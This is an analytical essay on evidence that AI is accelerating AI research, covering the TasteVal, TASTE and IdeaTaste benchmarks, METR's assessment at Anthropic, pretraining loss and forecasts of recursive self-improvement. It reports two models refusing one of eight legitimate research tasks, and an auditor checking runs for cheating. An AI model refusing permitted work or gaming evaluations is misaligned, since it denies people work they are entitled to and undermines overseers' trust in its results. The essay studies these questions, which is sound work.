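These habits did not stop the models from scoring well, perhaps because TasteVal's scoring has little noise, but they could be expensive in a laboratory where one experiment occupies thousands of chips. In TasteVal, all the development work fits on a single chip, scoring usually takes less than ten minutes, and the Researcher never has to coordinate with other researchers.

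Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 refused to work on one of the eight tasks. Jaffe and Sherburn treated the refusals as missing data and scored the two models on the remaining seven. Scoring everyone on only those seven hardly changes the results, which are 2.25x for Opus 5.5 and 1.68x for Fable 5.1, so the refusals do not explain the models' lead over the experts. The refusals still matter for the claim that an AI could run a research programme alone, because refusing a task there would be a failure.

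Claude models also fill most of the supporting roles. The Coder, the Liaison and both monitors run on Opus 4.8, and a Claude Researcher might write descriptions that suit them better. Jaffe and Sherburn tested whether splitting the work between two agents hurt performance, and found that Opus 4.8 scored 0.84x with the split and 0.80x when it did everything itself. That result is reassuring, but it came from a Claude model, so it doesn't show whether the arrangement is equally fair to OpenAI's models. An auditor based on Opus 5.5 also checked the runs for cheating, including Opus 5.5's own. People confirmed the cases it flagged, none of which were official submissions by current frontier models.

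Other features of the test probably make the models look worse than they are. P-Zero made little effort to find the instructions and tools that would get the best work from them. It also compared a model's $282 run with a $9,123 one, and with the larger budget the model could do several runs and keep the best. AI companies may not yet have trained their models specifically for experimental taste, and if so, progress could speed up once they do.

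### Choosing the problem

TasteVal's most important omission is that its Researcher never chooses what to research. This is easy to overlook. For example, the political scientists Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, described TasteVal's finding as a doubling every three months in AI's ability "to self-direct research".

Hall and Myers's own benchmark, SnyderBench, suggests that the distinction matters. It compares AI proposals with the published work of a leading scholar of political economy. The newest models designed better studies than the published ones but mostly failed to choose better questions. Political economy is far from machine learning, and one scholar's work is a narrow standard. Still, the models were stronger at the abilities TasteVal tests than at choosing questions, which it leaves out.

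In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu, Ning and colleagues (2026) at Carnegie Mellon University found a different weakness. They gave six language models the literature up to 2025 in four research areas, collected more than 90,000 research proposals, and compared the proposals with the papers that researchers in those areas published in 2026. The models matched people in their broad directions but fell far behind in the concrete approaches they suggested.

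That finding seems to conflict with TasteVal, where models chose concrete approaches very well. Feedback may explain the difference. A Researcher in TasteVal can try an approach, see the score and change course, whereas a proposal in IdeaTaste has to be right before anyone runs an experiment. IdeaTaste also scores ideas by how closely they resemble what people went on to do, so a better idea that nobody pursued would score badly. Anthropic's similarly named TASTE benchmark has the same limitation, since it scores models on whether they share experienced researchers' preferences between safety proposals. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) reports that Fable 5 shared those preferences 60 percent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 percent for people.

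### Putting the results into forecasts

Jaffe and Sherburn tried their growth rate in the AI Futures Model, which forecasts how quickly AI will advance once it automates coding. One input to the model is how much research taste improves as AI becomes more capable in general, and the model's makers had previously set this number by judgement.

General capability in this exercise means a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, which Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks. Since GPT-5.2, the compute multiplier had doubled with every 4.6 points on the index (interval 3.1–8.8), compared with every 15.7 points before. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the AI Futures Model's authors, had assumed a doubling about every 8 points. Replacing his number with 4.6 gave these results over 10,000 simulations:

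| Outcome | Kokotajlo's number | TasteVal's number |
|---|---|---|
| Simulations with a taste-only singularity | 51% | 88% |
| Median date of artificial superintelligence | 2030.5 | 2028.9 |
| Chance of superintelligence before 2030 | 46% | 69% |

In a taste-only singularity, better research taste speeds up AI research, which improves taste again, so each doubling of the speed takes less time than the one before, even without extra chips. The two median dates are mid-2030 and the last weeks of 2028. Superintelligence comes later than full RSI, the milestone in Clark's forecast, so a median near the end of 2028 would leave room for full RSI in 2027, but the exercise doesn't estimate when it would happen.

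Jaffe and Sherburn call these figures naive extrapolations, not forecasts. The figures depend on three assumptions: the growth rate since December 2025 will continue, it applies to large experiments on many chips as well as small ones on a single chip, and the parts of taste that TasteVal does not measure, such as choosing problems, improve at the same rate. Nothing in TasteVal supports the third assumption, and if those parts improve more slowly, the new dates are too early. Evidence that models choose problems badly today does not refute the assumption, because a weak ability can still improve quickly.

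The data also do not clearly contradict Kokotajlo's figure of 8 points per doubling, which is inside TasteVal's interval (the upper end is 8.8). The exercise shows that the AI Futures Model is very sensitive to this number, but TasteVal has not yet measured it precisely enough to show which column of the table is more accurate. The two projects are not entirely independent, because Kokotajlo and two of his co-authors on the AI Futures Model advised P-Zero on the design of TasteVal.

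A second calculation uses an economic model by Tom Cunningham and colleagues, in which AI can keep speeding up its own progress if the logarithm of research effort rises by more than 0.154 per ECI point. They had estimated a rise of about 0.09 from the speed-ups that people reported, which is below that threshold, but they had left out research taste, which Jaffe and Sherburn add. A doubling of effective experimental computing every 4.6 points raises its logarithm by ln 2/4.6, or about 0.151, per point.

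With this addition, progress becomes self-sustaining if the return to researcher quality is above about 0.21. Cunningham and colleagues put that return between 0.15 and 0.3, so most of their range meets the condition. But this threshold applies only to a laboratory where AI directs every experiment and no research money goes to people. If a third of the spending still goes to human researchers, progress sustains itself only in the upper half of the range. If experiments also take more than about 30 percent of the budget, it does not sustain itself anywhere in the range.

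## Whether skill in mathematics carries over to AI research

Clark gave no direct evidence that creativity in mathematics carries over to AI research. AI's mathematical results in 2026 support his forecast only if whatever made AI good at proofs also makes it good at improving AI.

### How a proof differs from an experiment

An AI system trying to prove a theorem can use Lean to check its proof with little computation, and once it has proved an intermediate step, it can rely on that step from then on.

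Experiments on AI models give less certain answers, because random variation between training runs can look like a small improvement. Repeating the experiment helps, but slowly, because the random error in an average shrinks only with the square root of the number of runs. Suppose scores typically vary by 0.4 points between identical runs, and a researcher wants to know whether a new method adds 0.2 points. After four runs of each version, the random error in the comparison is about 0.28 points, which is larger than the improvement. Reducing it to 0.07 takes 64 runs of each version.

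Scale is another difficulty, because a technique that helps a small model may do nothing for one a thousand times its size, whereas a theorem about all whole numbers holds for the large ones too. The only sure test is to train the large model. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, cites outside estimates that the biggest training runs take three to four months.

Still, much AI research resembles a proof search more than this suggests, because the results are easy to check. When an agent makes a model's software run three times as fast, anyone can confirm it by timing the software and testing that the outputs have not changed. The parts furthest from mathematics are deciding what to measure and guessing which small-scale results will hold in a large model.

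### Patel's case for transfer

In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, the podcaster Patel (2026) made the fullest argument that AI's progress in mathematics is a preview of its progress in AI research. Earlier in the year he would have said superintelligence was most of a decade away. By 13 November he expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within a couple of months.

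He first concedes a point to the philosopher Toby Ord, who sees very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or open new fields of mathematics. Patel replies that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without being able to do either. He thinks current systems succeed on well-defined problems through persistence and a superhuman ability to connect ideas from neighbouring fields.

Patel then argues that the ability to work through thousands of narrow questions is more useful in AI research than in mathematics. Mathematicians mainly want understanding, so a new concept such as group theory matters more to them than a long list of settled conjectures. AI companies want a recipe that makes training cheaper or models smarter, and they will use one that works even if nobody can explain it.

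Clark thought AI had become creative and that creativity generalises, whereas Patel thinks AI research needs little of the creativity that AI still lacks. Patel's view is close to what Clark believed in May. It has the advantage that it does not depend on the famous proofs being more than mostly recombinations of known ideas.

His main example is the transformer. Patel reports that Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher, thinks people could have invented it two years earlier. Many researchers had already identified attention, its central mechanism, as a way to train in parallel and carry information across long passages. A system good at connecting ideas might have put the pieces together sooner.

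The example has the same weakness as van den Essen's reconstruction of the Jacobian counterexample, because Douglas already knows which combination worked. A researcher in 2015 had many plausible combinations to consider and had to run an experiment to rule each one out. The agents in InnovationEval were given a very similar task and fell far short of the human technique.

Patel also says little about how much computing power it takes to test an idea, which can be a lot even when the problem is well defined. OpenAI's agents exchanged millions of messages about Navier–Stokes without having to train a model to check their ideas. A search of that length for a better way to train frontier models would have to use small models as stand-ins, and the results might not hold for larger ones. Patel's argument is therefore most convincing for improvements that already show up in small models. If there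 are many of those, they could be enough to produce a better successor.

### Research without a checkable answer

Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, attributes much of AI's recent progress in mathematics and coding to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In this training, a model answers problems that a program can mark, and the training strengthens the patterns of text that led to correct answers. Salvaggio accepts that the resulting skills are real, but he objects to the inference that models must also be advancing in the other abilities they would need to improve themselves.

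Epoch AI looked for an acceleration in AI capabilities around the time reasoning models appeared, and found one in three of its four measures. The fourth, based on a benchmark called WeirdML V2, did not speed up, and a single straight line fitted it best. WeirdML gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. One explanation Epoch AI offers is that companies had not aimed their reinforcement learning at such conditions. If that is right, the training sped up progress in the skills it targeted much more than in a related one.

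Salvaggio also relies on the shadow evaluation, in which an agent failed at original AI research, and he warns against blaming the failure on the limits of one model. But the model's age does matter, since newer models do much better on TasteVal. Unlike the shadow evaluation, though, TasteVal gives its Researcher a score to follow, so nobody yet knows whether a newer agent would abandon a failing approach without one.

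He also worries that agents working together may keep returning to the same ideas, because they are usually copies of one model. He compares this to microphone feedback. In the Navier–Stokes search, copies of one model found a mechanism that specialists had not, which partly answers this concern. But OpenAI's staff helped keep that search varied, and in full RSI the AI would have to do that itself.

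#### TASTE

Choosing what to investigate is the research skill whose results are hardest to check. TASTE, an AI safety benchmark that a team from Anthropic and its Fellows Program published in August 2026, measures part of this skill.

Baig and colleagues began with 93 proposals that people had written for the Fellows Program. They had Claude Opus 4.6 infer the question that might have prompted each one, added questions of their own, and had the same model write new proposals to answer them all. Four experienced safety researchers scored the proposals for each question from 1 to 5, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

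Before the discussions, researchers agreed 53 percent of the time, barely better than chance. Agreement rose to 68 percent for judgements that researchers still felt strongly about afterwards. Some disputes were about whether a technique would work, and others arose because someone had misread the proposal. Baig and colleagues kept only strong judgements in which the two scores differed by at least two points. These 92 pairs gave the 77 percent estimate of human agreement. A stricter method, using only pairs in which another researcher had scored both proposals, gave 83 percent but covered just 50 pairs.

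Claude Fable 5 scored highest, at 60 percent. With so few pairs, each model's result is uncertain by about 10 percentage points either way, and almost every model scored within the range that guessing could produce. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, both excellent agents on other tests, scored close to chance.

Fable 5 scored 69 percent on the 74 pairs that compared answers to different questions. If those 74 are part of the 92, it got only about 4 of the other 18 right, much worse than guessing. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that models shown two answers to the same question give too much weight to how directly each one answers it. An experienced researcher may prefer the answer that strays from the question towards something more important.

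A lack of feedback may explain models' poor results on IdeaTaste, and it is also a likely reason for this skill to lag behind running experiments. Companies also can't train models in this skill the way they train them in mathematics, because no program can mark the answers and human experts disagree too often to do the marking instead.

Safety research may be unusually hard for AI. It often requires forecasting the behaviour of systems that don't exist yet, or deciding whether a model believes what it writes. Researchers trying to make models more capable can at least check later whether a score went up. AI could become good at increasing capability well before it becomes good at choosing safety research. Baig and colleagues built TASTE partly because safety work may need to be automated if AI development outpaces it.

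### METR's measurements at Anthropic

All of these tests are stand-ins for real AI research, which METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined directly. According to a summary by the website Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use.

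METR's main public measure was AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, AECI scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

Overall, METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate.

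The comparison period affects the result. According to Epoch AI, the best scores on its index began rising 90 percent faster in April 2024, so METR's baseline was already a fast period for the industry as a whole. It may have been a slow period for Anthropic, and METR lists this possibility among the reasons its estimate could be too high. When METR included models from all developers, the acceleration fell to 1.4 times. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, which would exaggerate its later progress, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

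Unreleased models explain some of the difference between METR's figure and what outsiders had seen. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone looking only at the public models could see a single jump, with the pace otherwise unchanged. Adding recent internal models raised an earlier estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thought that factors other than AI had probably helped start the acceleration in late 2025.

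The public cannot check the 80 percent figure. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and METR writes that the company redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to protect information that could speed up other developers. The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, details of possible bottlenecks and the reasons for crediting AI. METR says much of it had several plausible interpretations, so seeing it might not have settled the matter for outsiders.

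Salvaggio describes the report as commissioned by Anthropic. METR says it took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for data analysis. METR's dependence on access is a more serious concern than money. METR acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect the access companies give it in future. Before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides computing between capabilities and safety. One member of METR's team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work.

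Anthropic's coming share sale gave it a reason to want the figure high, but its safety policy gave it a reason to want the figure low, because the policy sets a threshold at twice the fastest pace the company had sustained before AI contributed much. In a public document in August, the company said AI was making its research significantly faster, though "not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that the company was less certain in the private version, where its central estimate was just below two and it considered exceeding two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning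 threshold.

### New ideas or faster engineering

Progress could double because AI has good ideas or because it carries out people's ideas much faster, and METR's findings point mainly to speed. AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of model training, although researchers told METR of "signs of life" that suggested such contributions might come soon.

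Figures on how much AI the companies use cannot settle the question. Patel cites Anthropic's estimate that Claude led more than 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1 percent in February. At OpenAI, the tenth of researchers who used coding agents most went from using about $1,000 worth a day to more than $7,000 over the summer. These figures show that AI is doing far more of the work, but a person may still have decided what was worth doing. Anthropic itself thinks the eightfold rise in code merged per engineer almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

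In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimated in three steps how much faster researchers would have to work to double overall progress. She works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence.

AI capability grows partly because companies train with more computing power and partly because they find better algorithms. If computing power keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to improve more than twice as fast to double the overall rate of progress. If each had supplied half of past progress, algorithms would have to improve three times as fast, since half of 1 plus half of 3 is 2. Cotra allows for a range of two to three times because both the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain.

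Finding better algorithms takes both labour from researchers and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally, so that output is proportional to the square root of their product. If computing power stays fixed, doubling output requires four times as much labour, and tripling it requires nine times as much.

Finally, the easy improvements run out sooner when research moves faster, so keeping up that pace takes more and more labour. Cotra estimates perhaps a tenfold gain, with wide uncertainty. She compares it to giving every researcher ten days for each day that passes outside, which would help more than having ten times as many researchers because large teams lose time to coordination. Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about twelvefold.

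The calculation counts all of AI's work as extra labour, so it cannot separate ideas from execution. The two are connected, since a researcher with ten times as many working days can try some ideas years sooner. People at Anthropic could still be coming up with most of the ideas, but much faster because of AI.

That supports Clark's conclusion better than his reasoning, because AI research can speed up a great deal without the creativity he saw in mathematics. But an AI that multiplies the work of human researchers is still some way from one that can work without them, and full RSI would require the contributions METR found missing.

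### What OpenAI's pretraining loss adds

On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist released a different kind of internal evidence in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). He argues that AI companies mostly use various techniques to harness the intelligence produced by one simple process, training a model to predict a very large amount of data. He proposes measuring that process directly.

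Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns to predict the next token of text. Its loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, and lower values of both are better. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one quarter would have a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing at random among four options.

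OpenAI published results for 13 models it had trained since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same hidden sample of its own code. Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two lines to these results in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. The logarithm of perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. If these are natural logarithms, perplexity fell by about 2 percent a year in the first period and 14 percent a year in the second.

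gw suggests that OpenAI fixed its problems with pretraining, applied a backlog of human research and then used computing power that it had not been able to exploit before. This is a more ordinary explanation than the obvious one, that AI had begun to improve its own training. OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years, and its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. gw considers this the explanation that others must improve on and thinks METR should have included it.

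The dates support gw's explanation for the first part of the drop. A model that came out in early 2026 depended on research from 2025. Anthropic estimates that even in February, Claude led less than 1 percent of its AI research, and OpenAI was probably not far ahead. AI could have contributed more to the later models, but the loss figures alone can't show how much.

The measurement may also be unreliable. OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the published figures may not correct for that, according to Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026). The code sample is small, and Ord has suggested that the curve's shape could be an artefact.

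Loss also leaves out reinforcement learning, as Kaplan (2026) pointed out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* when he published Anthropic's loss curve on 4 December. For example, Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, and that much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. The opposite mismatch appeared in 2026, when OpenAI's loss data broke from their earlier trend but two general capability indices did not. METR tried to explain this in a note of 5 December. Its hypothesis, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), is that models differ in how well they use longer outputs.

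Pretraining produces a general ability to predict text and code, so improving it should help with both mathematics and AI research. Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers may help mostly with problems of that kind. The pretraining loss of OpenAI's models hardly changed from 2023 to late 2025, which suggests that most of their progress in mathematics came from reinforcement learning. The cause of the large improvement in 2026 is less clear. gw guesses that the model that solved Navier–Stokes came from the same pretraining as GPT-6.2 Astra, one of the models with sharply lower loss. If so, a general improvement probably contributed to the solution, which gives Clark a better reason than the proof itself to expect the improvement to carry over to AI research.

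### Whether better AI would keep speeding up AI

Naam (2026) objects in *Where's the “intelligence explosion”?* that even if AI learns to do AI research, each improvement may be too small to bring about the next. Naam, a futurist and science fiction author, estimates that the self-improvement loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself.

Suppose the loop is weak, and each unit of improvement leads to another 0.2 units. The total is 1 + 0.2 + 0.04 and so on, which comes to 1.25. AI research would be a quarter more productive than without the loop, and the effect would then die out. With 0.1 in place of 0.2, the total is 1.11. For the loop to sustain itself, each unit would have to lead to one more, and the sum would then have no limit.

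Naam's reasons include diminishing returns, ideas becoming harder to find, and the lack of any visible acceleration. METR reported an acceleration less than six weeks after he published on 27 September, which weakens the last reason. It doesn't refute the others, because research can speed up for a while even when the loop is too weak to sustain itself. The calculation that combined TasteVal's growth rate with Cunningham's economic model gave a result far closer to a self-sustaining loop, but only for a laboratory where AI directs every experiment. Naam says he could be wrong and asks for better data.

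In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) examines the most extreme possibility, in which capability grows without limit as a finite date approaches. He shows that this cannot happen unless the generation time, the time it takes to go once around the loop, rapidly approaches zero.

If every generation takes six months, only 20 fit into ten years, and 20 finite improvements make a finite total however large each one is. If the generations take 12 months, then 6, then 3, and keep halving, infinitely many fit into 24 months. The times have to shrink quickly enough, though. If the nth generation takes 12/n months, the times (12, 6, 4, 3 and so on) also approach zero, but their sum grows past any limit, so there is no date by which all the generations are finished.

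The extreme case can't happen as long as each generation needs a training run of several months, but change could still be dramatic. Ord points out that growth could be faster than exponential without ever becoming infinite, for example if yearly generations multiplied capability by 2, then 4, then 8.

Neither argument contradicts Clark's forecast. Naam asks whether even fully autonomous self-improvement would keep accelerating, and Ord asks how fast it could go. Clark predicted only when an AI would be able to train its successor unaided, which could happen even if the successor were only slightly better.

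### Clark's date and the AI Futures Project's

Four weeks after Clark's newsletter, the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, also moved its expectations to 2027. But its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecasts different events from Clark's.

| Forecast | What would have to happen | When |
|---|---|---|
| Clark, 12 October | AI becomes able to build its own successor with no human involved | More likely 2027 than 2028 |
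| AI Futures Project, 10 November: Superhuman AI Researcher | A company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI | Likely in 2027 |
| AI Futures Project, 10 November: Top-Expert-Dominating AI | AI is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks | 35 to 65 percent chance before 2028 |
| Patel, 13 November | AI is as good as the best humans at AI research | Within a couple of years, possibly a couple of months |

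A Superhuman AI Researcher is probably the harder of the first two milestones. A system could train a slightly better successor by following its developer's recipe and still be a worse researcher than the best people. Clark's milestone is stricter in one respect, because it leaves no job for a human, whereas a company could replace its researchers and keep its engineers and managers. But any company willing to part with the world's best researchers would presumably have AI that could produce a successor, which would make the AI Futures Project's claim the bolder one.

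It reached that claim by other means, as none of the forecasting methods in its summary uses the mathematical breakthroughs. The largest influence was METR's report, from which Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Crediting AI with 80 percent of the gain in METR's figure of 1.9 gives roughly the same number.

The figure surprised Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), who had reported in August, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, that their forecasts had barely changed. Kokotajlo, who expected the earliest dates, gave even odds at the time of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029. His version of their model gave a less than 4 percent chance of a speed-up of 1.7 or more by November.

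Lifland and colleagues used the new evidence to estimate a date in several ways. Extending the recent rise in research taste in a straight line gave July or September 2027. Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI had automated pointed to late 2027, and the staff's own reports of how much faster they worked pointed to mid-2028. The group also kept only the simulated histories from its full model in which AI was speeding up progress 1.7 times by November 2026, which gave a median date of February 2027. The median moved later when they also required a speed-up of 1.2 times in May, which ruled out many of the histories with the fastest growth.

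These methods rely heavily on the same company, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. If the acceleration at Anthropic is nearer 1.3 than 2, or if AI caused much less than 80 percent of it, several of the dates would all move later. Such a speed-up was also unlikely under the model, which is another reason for caution. The model may be wrong, but the measurement may instead be too high, and METR's range is consistent with a lower figure.

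Clark's forecast came before METR's report, but as a co-founder of Anthropic he may well have seen similar figures inside the company, so his forecast and the AI Futures Project's may not be fully independent. The AI Futures Project also assumed that no company or government would deliberately slow development much. Clark's forecast doesn't depend on that assumption because it is about what becomes possible. Kaplan's December article shows why the assumption matters. He wrote that companies must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight while they are uncertain about alignment.
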